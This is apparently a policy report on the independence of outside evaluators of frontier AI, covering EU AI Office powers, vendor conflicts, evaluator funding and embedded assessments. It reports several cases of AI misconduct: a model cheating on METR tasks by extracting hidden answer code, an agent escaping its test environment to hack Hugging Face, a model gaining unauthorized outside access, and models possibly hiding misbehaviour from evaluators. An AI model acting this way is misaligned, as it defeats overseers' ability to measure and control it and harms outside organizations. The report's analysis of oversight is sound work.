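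The proposed update would help because it covers contractors that support an agency on a subject while working for others with a competing interest in it. Congress ordered the update in 2022 after an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone. But Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the government later rewrote its purchasing rules without these changes, promising a policy at a later date.

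The update would let officials accept impaired objectivity if the benefits outweighed a manageable risk, but not an unfair competitive advantage. That makes sense for ordinary purchases but leaves a gap in safety testing, where a biased result can do much more harm than an unfair bid. The update also warns that a firewall may not be enough when the conflict involves an affiliated company, and Scale's promises about Meta are mostly about information.

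All these rules concern government purchases. Scale's announcement of the 2025 agreement mentions no payment, so they may never have applied to it.

### A research center with no developers to please

The government could instead give the work to a federally funded research center, such as the Lincoln Laboratory, which the Federation of American Scientists suggested as a check on the NSA. These centers do long-term work that neither agencies nor ordinary contractors can do as well. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's section *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives them unusual access to sensitive government and company data. In return, a center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, and its agreement with the sponsor must bar it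 from bidding against them for other federal work.

An ordinary contractor can test a developer's model for the government one year and sell that developer training data the next, unless its contract forbids it. A research center has almost no opportunity to do that, and developers would have less reason to fear that it would pass their secrets to a rival. A company can run a research center as a separate unit, but Scale would struggle to meet the conflict rule while Meta owned nearly half of Scale.

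The drawback is that a center depends on one sponsor, while a vendor has other customers. A center would therefore be better protected from developers than a vendor, but more exposed to the kind of political pressure that stopped CAISI's reports.

### Quicker to hire and easier to replace

Supporters of contracting can answer that a vendor with biologists and hackers on its staff can start as soon as it has a contract, while CAISI would have to recruit them on government salaries. If the work is bad, the agency can hire another vendor, which is much easier than closing a research center. This is a good argument when a new danger appears suddenly, although the 20-month wait for a chemistry benchmark counts against it.

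An agency can replace a vendor only if it can recognize bad work and carry on without that vendor. The contract should therefore give the government the questions, the software and the full records of each test. Otherwise a new vendor would have to start again, and its results would be hard to compare with the old ones. For the most serious risks, the government could also hire two vendors with different owners and customers. The proposed update to the conflict rules similarly recommends getting advice from more than one contractor.

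Scale's plan works best for foreign open-weight models, because CAISI can download the model the vendor tested and rerun any test whose result looks wrong.

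## The European AI Office and its outside evaluators

The European Union can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, which neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI can do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has held this power only since August 2, 2026, and exercises it through its AI Office. The office pays outside organizations to build many of its tests, and some of those organizations also test models for developers.

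### What developers must do themselves

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for breaching them during the first year.

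A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to carry out the duties. Signing it is voluntary. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will assume a developer that follows the Code is complying with the Act, while other developers must prove compliance another way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can skip this assessment only if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

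The first exception spares developers from paying for a full assessment of every minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, and models can change a lot between releases, as GPT-6 Astra's jump in hacking ability showed.

The second exception worries me more, because a developer that starts looking late or offers poor terms may well find no evaluator. The think tank interface argued that developers should be excused only if they had searched for four weeks and found no one qualified. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that developers would have a list of those they could trust with their secrets.

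To qualify, an evaluator must have relevant technical expertise from academic or professional work and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, the developer provides access to the model, including its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than most outside evaluators get, although the Code doesn't specify how much access a particular test needs.

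Independence is harder to define than expertise. In June 2026, eleven months after the Code came out, the AI Office was still asking experts what it should require of evaluators hired by developers. It planned an online workshop on the question for July, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Whatever it requires, these evaluators will have a contract with the company they assess, so Groves and colleagues would call them second parties.

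### The power to demand a model

The Commission's own evaluations don't depend on the developer's choice of tester. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of the relevant part of the Act, allows them for two purposes. One is to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, which works like this:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office consults a board of representatives from the EU's member countries and can then begin an evaluation.
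3. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission formally requests access to the model, giving its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
5. The AI Office tests the model, or independent experts do so on the Commission's behalf.

The other purpose is to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office can do this without first finding the developer's documents inadequate, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel, which also advises on how to evaluate models, has 60 independent experts, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026).

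The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces. The Commission can also ask to use the computers that host the model and to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. It can order developers to switch off logging where that is necessary to protect the evaluation, whereas AISI has to ask them not to log its questions.

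Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer who refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law.

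Before fining a developer, the Commission must disclose the documents behind its preliminary findings, with business secrets removed, and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. These safeguards matter because the Commission both collects the evidence and imposes the penalty, a concentration of power that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

All these powers apply in late 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 92.

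### How independent is independent enough?

Experts appointed for a Commission evaluation must meet the same conditions as members of the scientific panel, including the Article 68 requirement that they be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A strict reading of this requirement could exclude almost anyone who has recently tested unreleased models, since developers control access to those models.

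The July regulation is more flexible. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Previous appointments by the Commission are also a factor, presumably because an expert who depends on the Commission for work may want to please it.

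None of these ties automatically disqualifies anyone. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. The developer can object but has no veto.

Twelve months is a short time for evaluators that rely on repeat contracts. An evaluator could work for OpenAI, wait a year, test an OpenAI model for the Commission and then work for OpenAI again. The regulation requires experts to remain independent throughout their appointment but doesn't set a waiting period afterward. The Commission should ask for one, because the hope of future work can bias a tester as much as a past contract can.

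### A €9 million tender

The AI Office began looking for outside help well before it could demand access to models. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from an EU program for digital technology, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports. There are six contracts, or lots:

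| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | €1.8 million |
| 2. Hacking | €2 million |
| 3. Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4. Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6. Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

For each of the first five lots, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how an AI model could cause harm and what level of risk is unacceptable. It then builds new tests that only the Commission may use, adapts existing public ones and reports regularly on new developments. The AI Office can also order red-teaming or uplift studies when it needs them.

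The contractors therefore influence the standard as well as the tests. Scale AI's plan at least had officials name the risks themselves. But the European arrangement is safer in one respect, because the Commission gets its own private tests and could rerun them without the company that wrote them.

At least two winning groups have announced themselves. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the first lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Three subcontractors provide expertise on threats and building tests. SecureBio (2026) says it will adapt its existing virology test, write new biological ones and measure how well human experts do on them for comparison. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the fourth lot, which covers manipulation.

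The consultancy Technopolis Group won the fifth lot with several partners, including the Dutch research organization TNO, and will work on it until the end of 2028. Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. That experience is useful, but a company that helps prepare rules and then wins work enforcing them has a reason to prefer rules that require a lot of outside help. This resembles the problem of biased ground rules in American procurement.

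The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes the tasks but sets no conflict-of-interest conditions, though these often appear in a contract's longer specifications. If the Commission appoints a contractor to evaluate a model under Article 92, the July regulation's independence rules also apply. But those rules were written for evaluations, so a contractor that only builds a test or suggests a danger threshold may not have to meet them.

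### The same evaluators on both sides

The two best-known contractors, SecureBio and FAR.AI, have also tested OpenAI models. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI describes its red-teaming of GPT-5 in *From Discovery to Deployment*. Neither contractor says who paid, but this matters less because the July regulation covers contracts as well as payments, and an evaluator would normally have to sign an agreement before using an unreleased model.

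If SecureBio had such an agreement with OpenAI, the Commission would have to consider it before appointing SecureBio to evaluate a model from OpenAI or Google. The Commission might still appoint SecureBio, because few organizations can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and those with no links to any developer may be the least experienced.

Both groups also work with other governments. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI, and FAR.AI works with AISI. These clients make them less dependent on any one developer. But when the three governments appear to agree, they could partly be relying on the judgment of the same few people.

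I don't see evidence that either group has been lenient with a developer. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol included an alarming result, and FAR.AI says its work on GPT-5 shows that determined misuse is still hard to prevent. Leaks are the more practical danger, because a contractor that writes secret questions for the Commission could reveal their content while testing a similar model for a developer, even without sharing the questions themselves. Using separate staff for the two jobs would help, although a small nonprofit may have only one or two people who can do either.

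### Forty people and a small budget

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, who told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. These employees have to supervise developers across the world as well as test models, and there are far fewer of them than the hundreds Stein and colleagues envisioned.

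The tender is small. Its €9.08 million over three years comes to about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of AISI's average annual budget, although the tender doesn't cover the salaries of the AI Office's own staff. The first lot provides €600,000 a year for six organizations to work on four kinds of weapons, an average of €100,000 per organization, which is perhaps enough for one specialist. Hiring one would leave little for the computing power that thorough tests need, and legal access to a model doesn't cover that cost.

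The Commission could use its powers selectively. Developers would hire evaluators for routine tests under the Code, and the AI Office would recheck a few models where the danger was greatest or the report looked suspicious. An evaluator that had gone easy on a client would then risk public embarrassment. The two arrangements complement each other:

| | Outside evaluation under the Code | The Commission's own evaluation |
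|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer, guided by the Code | The Commission, with help from contractors |
| Who tests? | An outside evaluator, alongside the developer | The AI Office or its appointed experts |
| Who chooses the tester? | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays? | The developer, if the evaluator charges | EU taxpayers |
| Who sees the results? | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The Commission, plus the developer if it faces a fine |
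| Who can act on them? | The developer or the Commission | The Commission |

### Letters before tests

So far the AI Office has mostly sent questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler says companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

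More than 30 companies had received requests by September 1, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such a request is a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

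The hardest case so far concerns two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both developers volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The AI Office has therefore started to check how developers use outside evaluators, which it could not insist on under any voluntary agreement.

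There is no public sign that the AI Office has gone further and evaluated a model under Article 92, and it may face a legal challenge if it tries to do so in this case. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the doubters are right, the Commission's power would be weakest before release, when finding a dangerous ability does the most good. AISI often tests models at that stage with the developer's voluntary cooperation.

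The AI Office could avoid this dispute by starting with a model already on sale in Europe. Its staff would then learn, before an emergency, how long a developer takes to hand over the weights, whether the new private tests work and how much the computing costs.

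## Evaluators that depend on AI developers for access and money

Most outside evaluators can't demand a model, as the European Commission can. They test an unreleased model because its developer invited them, and the developer can stop inviting them. Developers therefore largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money reduces that control but still depends on the developer for access.

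### How OpenAI engages an evaluator

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts in November 2025, along with a description of how it works with outsiders. The process goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI chooses an evaluator and a type of work. The evaluator may test the model with its own methods, review OpenAI's methods, or supply specialists who try the model on tasks from their own field.
2. The evaluator signs a nondisclosure agreement.
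3. OpenAI provides access, by default to a version it intends to release. If the test requires more, it may add a version without trained refusals or let the evaluator read the model's reasoning.
4. The evaluator runs its tests in whatever time remains before release.
5. OpenAI pays in money or free use of its models, unless the evaluator declines.
6. OpenAI checks the evaluator's report for confidential information and factual errors, and has to approve it before publication.

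Reviewing a test's methods makes sense when outsiders lack the resources to repeat it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this, and OpenAI asked evaluators to critique the experiment instead of repeating it. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

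The contracts define confidential information broadly, to include the evaluator's own work, the terms of the agreement, and the output of any model version that the public can't use when the evaluator wants to publish. Releasing a version lifts the restriction on its output, but OpenAI doesn't release the versions without refusals. OpenAI therefore keeps control over results from the versions that best show what a malicious user could do with a model, though it did let SecureBio publish an alarming result from one of them.

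Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, and the strictest covers unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a code name.

METR (2026) was unusually open about these terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the report only for secrets, and METR changed no conclusions after the review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. It told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

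The same test shows how much an evaluator's judgment can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes.

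METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR could have published only the lowest, most reassuring figure without breaking its own rules. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could make many such choices that readers of the final report might never notice.

### Days instead of weeks

Some evaluators said in July 2026 that they were getting only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Developers also often had several evaluators share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

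A short deadline is much harder to meet when evaluators share a connection to the model. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks, the model gets ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses two million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The test needs four billion tokens, which takes just under three days at a million tokens a minute. If four evaluators share that allowance equally, each one's test takes 11 days, by which time the model may already be public. Making fewer attempts would save time but could miss a rare success.

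Good tests are also getting more expensive to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, while the European AI Office's entire contract for hacking tests is worth €2 million. When Canal raised the problem with a frontier developer, it suggested letting the model search for flaws on the open internet, which would be cheaper but would make other people's systems part of the test.

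Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short deadlines, limited access and costly tests all arise because developers share their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." This dependence explains the deadlines and usage caps better than it explains the price of software flaws, which would be just as high for an evaluator with a legal right of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also found that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous.

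### Money and access are separate problems

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid taking developers' money. It is a nonprofit funded by donations, and it takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had never accepted payment from a frontier developer for running an evaluation. Its funders include AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. However, it uses large amounts of free computing on AI companies' models.

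METR doesn't charge developers, but it still needs them to give it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on private information from several companies, acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with them and that this influenced the project's design. For example, the project included a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without the public finding out. METR also removed some colorful supporting details without marking each removal. It may have needed to make these concessions to produce any report at all, and it deserves credit for disclosing them.

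Apollo Research, by contrast, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors and began building tools to monitor AI agents that write code. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research. In its conflict-of-interest policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo advocates fair payment for evaluators.

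Apollo's monitoring tools create a bigger conflict of interest than its evaluation fees do. Apollo plans to sell the tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could include developers whose models it tests. It would then have a reason to keep those developers happy even if it tested their models for free. A finding that agents need closer monitoring could also help its sales. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. The board currently has three seats, so only one is reserved, and a six-seat board would have two. The other directors could outvote the independent ones on either board.

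Vendors usually get their first funding from investors. Irregular announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million. Harmony Intelligence, a smaller vendor, is a public benefit company. In *Third-Party Evals*, a talk he gave when the company was a year old, its chief executive said it had four research engineers and worked only on evaluations, red-teaming and audits for catastrophic risks. Because it sells nothing else, a company like that avoids conflicts of interest from other products but has no other income if a large developer stops hiring it.

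Developers can also influence evaluators by hiring their staff. Barnes wrote that METR needs people who could otherwise work for frontier developers, so it has to compete with those companies on pay. A researcher who hopes to get a job at OpenAI has a conflict of interest even if OpenAI has never paid the researcher's employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and evaluators in either direction. A waiting period would reduce the conflict, but in such a small field it could also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

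*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organizations are not independent of AI companies at all. This is fair about access, but it treats very different evaluators alike. Unlike a vendor, METR has no fee to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. Experiments with factory inspectors in Gujarat provide better evidence than any AI case of how much it matters that the inspected company pays the inspector.

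### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the set, and Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded in January 2025 to complaints that some of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It had agreed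 verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back some problems to check whether it had. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the partnership.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but people who read about FrontierMath in November needed to know that one developer had paid for the test and could see most of it. A developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on the answers, for instance by learning which skills to improve. The mathematicians might also have refused to help or asked for different terms if they had known this.

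Epoch could at least run the test itself. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, which had probably used more computing power, and Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems. The gap is a reason for buyers not to assume that a developer's announced score applies to the product they get, but given these differences, it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

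Epoch AI now promises to disclose sponsorship and any industry access to its data. Epoch's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for developing FrontierMath and for a 2026 audit of its data, and also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch gets most of its money from donors, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, and it asks for full editorial independence when choosing projects. It also has a small stake in the industry it studies, because it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

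The contract that kept Epoch quiet was not the only one to require confidentiality. In the contract extracts that OpenAI published ten months later, the terms of an agreement are still confidential. An evaluator that signed such a clause might need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee, which could be why so many reports on OpenAI's models omit who paid. Every contract should let the evaluator disclose who funded the work, how much they paid and what they could see before publication.

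### What companies did with the findings

An honest report does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is an attempt to measure how often that happens. Its four researchers collected 449 reports that public institutes, universities and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

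| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Unfavorable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might reveal a safety hazard by developers' own standards | 211 |
| Findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

Companies counted as responding to a finding only if they publicly described a particular fix, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and credited the finding for it. By this measure, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 unfavorable findings, but only one case involved binding action.

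The study measures only whether the public can see that developers respond, so companies may have acted on some of the other 86%. A developer may fix a weakness quietly because an announcement would help attackers, or fix it without naming the person who found it. Findings that AISI reports to developers in private may not appear in the sample.

The study also can't settle whether payment or access makes evaluators too lenient. Its sample includes academics who tested released models without the developer's help. A useful next step would be to compare how serious the problems are that paid, unpaid and uninvited evaluators find in the same model. This comparison would still be difficult, because developers may ask paid evaluators to look for different things than the others do.

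### Why developers want to choose

Developers argue for choosing their own evaluators mostly on grounds of security and competence. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organizations can test a frontier model both rigorously and securely, and that the quality of their methods varies. An evaluator may need a version of the model with weakened safeguards, which would be dangerous if it leaked. The Forum wants evaluators to prove they can protect such access before they get it, and to receive only the information they need.

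Developers also know when a test would be most informative. A model far from a dangerous level of ability may need only a check of the company's own results, while a model near that level warrants a new test by people using other methods. A biologist may be the best person to plan one evaluation but no help with the next. A fixed rota of evaluators could waste scarce experts' time on minor updates, and a bad evaluator could delay a release without making anyone safer.

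These are good reasons to let a developer reject an evaluator that can't keep a secret, but weaker reasons to let it choose freely among those that can. The developer could prefer one that is competent and discreet but rarely finds anything, and nobody outside the company would know which others it had turned down. The rule about minimum information also has a weakness, because an evaluator often can't tell what it needs until it has seen something suspicious. As long as developers choose the evaluators, new ones will find it hard to get the experience that would qualify them.

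Developers also have some influence over evaluation standards. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, advice on designing outside evaluations that it hoped would inform emerging standards. The company has run more tests than almost anyone, so its advice is worth having, but it shouldn't decide how strictly others test its models.

### Four levels of assurance

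Some of the problems with outside evaluation would remain even if developers had no influence over it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues listed the weaknesses they saw in December 2025:

- Public reports often leave out the methods and sometimes don't even name the evaluator.
- Most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has.
- Methods vary widely in quality, and models may have seen some test questions in training.
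- There are few standards, and evaluators work under confidential contracts written for each job.
- Tests happen once, although developers keep changing their products.
- Evaluators concentrate on models and pay little attention to how the company is run.
- Only a few developers take part, all voluntarily, and evaluators depend on their goodwill.

A legal right of access would help with the second and last items but not with leaked test questions or careless methods, so a fully independent evaluator could still be wrong.

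Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, from the outside, and some internal information | Already done |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
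| 3. High | Several years | Every model, system and decision | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, including computer hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Perhaps late 2027 |

First-level auditors mostly take the company's word. They might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they couldn't rule out that the company had a more dangerous model it hadn't mentioned. Second-level auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get, which should expose carelessness and selective reporting. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception.

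The dates in the table were estimates that assumed heavy investment. The two highest levels also need technology that doesn't exist yet, such as records of computer use that a company can't secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for those with the most advanced models. The labels would be useful right away because they would stop a company from presenting three weeks of outside testing as a full audit.

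### Evaluators inside the company

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why testing a model from outside is no longer enough. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. A later model that seemed better behaved might have improved, or might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR concluded that ordinary pre-release testing could not distinguish the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A model can also do harm before release, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

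In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe the second such assessment, which followed the Hugging Face incident. Staff from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its agents had behaved. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

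Developers then made bigger promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12 by promising employee-level access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that a company can withdraw a unilateral promise without anyone else's agreement.

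The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organizations, endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. Its general standard for outside evaluations covers independence, access and transparency. Such standards help because an evaluator can more easily insist on a right when all its competitors insist on it too. They work only if members are willing to turn down a developer that refuses their terms, and a developer can still hire an evaluator outside the coalition.

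Charnock and colleagues recommend more specific terms. Evaluators should see whatever comparable employees can see and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and it would have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. That last requirement would fix much of the problem the Belfer Center found. Stephen Casper contributed to this proposal, the Belfer study and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

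On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise because OpenAI gives each group only some of the resources its own researchers use. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

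Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

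Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a less independent role. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. An evaluator's owners have a conflict of interest if the company being evaluated might buy them out.

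OpenAI's program improves on an ordinary pre-release test in several ways, but it leaves the choice of evaluator and the power to act where they were:

| | Ordinary pre-release test | Apollo's assessment inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The evaluator picks its methods; the developer defines how much danger is too much | Apollo tests four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developer |
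| Who tests? | An outside evaluator, from its own office | Six Apollo employees working within OpenAI |
| Who chooses the tester? | The developer | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The developer, donors or investors | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; fees not stated |
| Who sees the results? | The developer, then the public if the developer approves | OpenAI, then the public, with confidential details removed |
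| Who can act on them? | The developer | OpenAI |

Even employee-level access wouldn't guarantee a sound conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. During the six-day investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators were on site but couldn't examine the model that had caused the trouble. Six people could easily spend four months reading the files that OpenAI's staff found for them. To produce evidence, evaluators need to pick their own samples, repeat important experiments and say which questions they couldn't answer.

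Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses part of this problem. Apollo's staff can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells them unless they can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. This protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep an inconvenient remark out of the report. But if OpenAI refuses to vouch for something, Apollo can publish the refusal.

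## Inspectors paid by the inspected in Gujarat and in credit ratings

Nobody knows how often AI evaluators soften a report to please a developer, because people rarely repeat their tests. Economists have measured how often pollution auditors did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers hired the agencies that rated their bonds, is a bigger but less clear-cut example.

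### Audits for less than the cost of the tests

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. The factories discussed here each chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and take air and water samples. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the board could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports.

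*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were unreliable, and factory owners sued to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow up on them.

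### Two systems side by side

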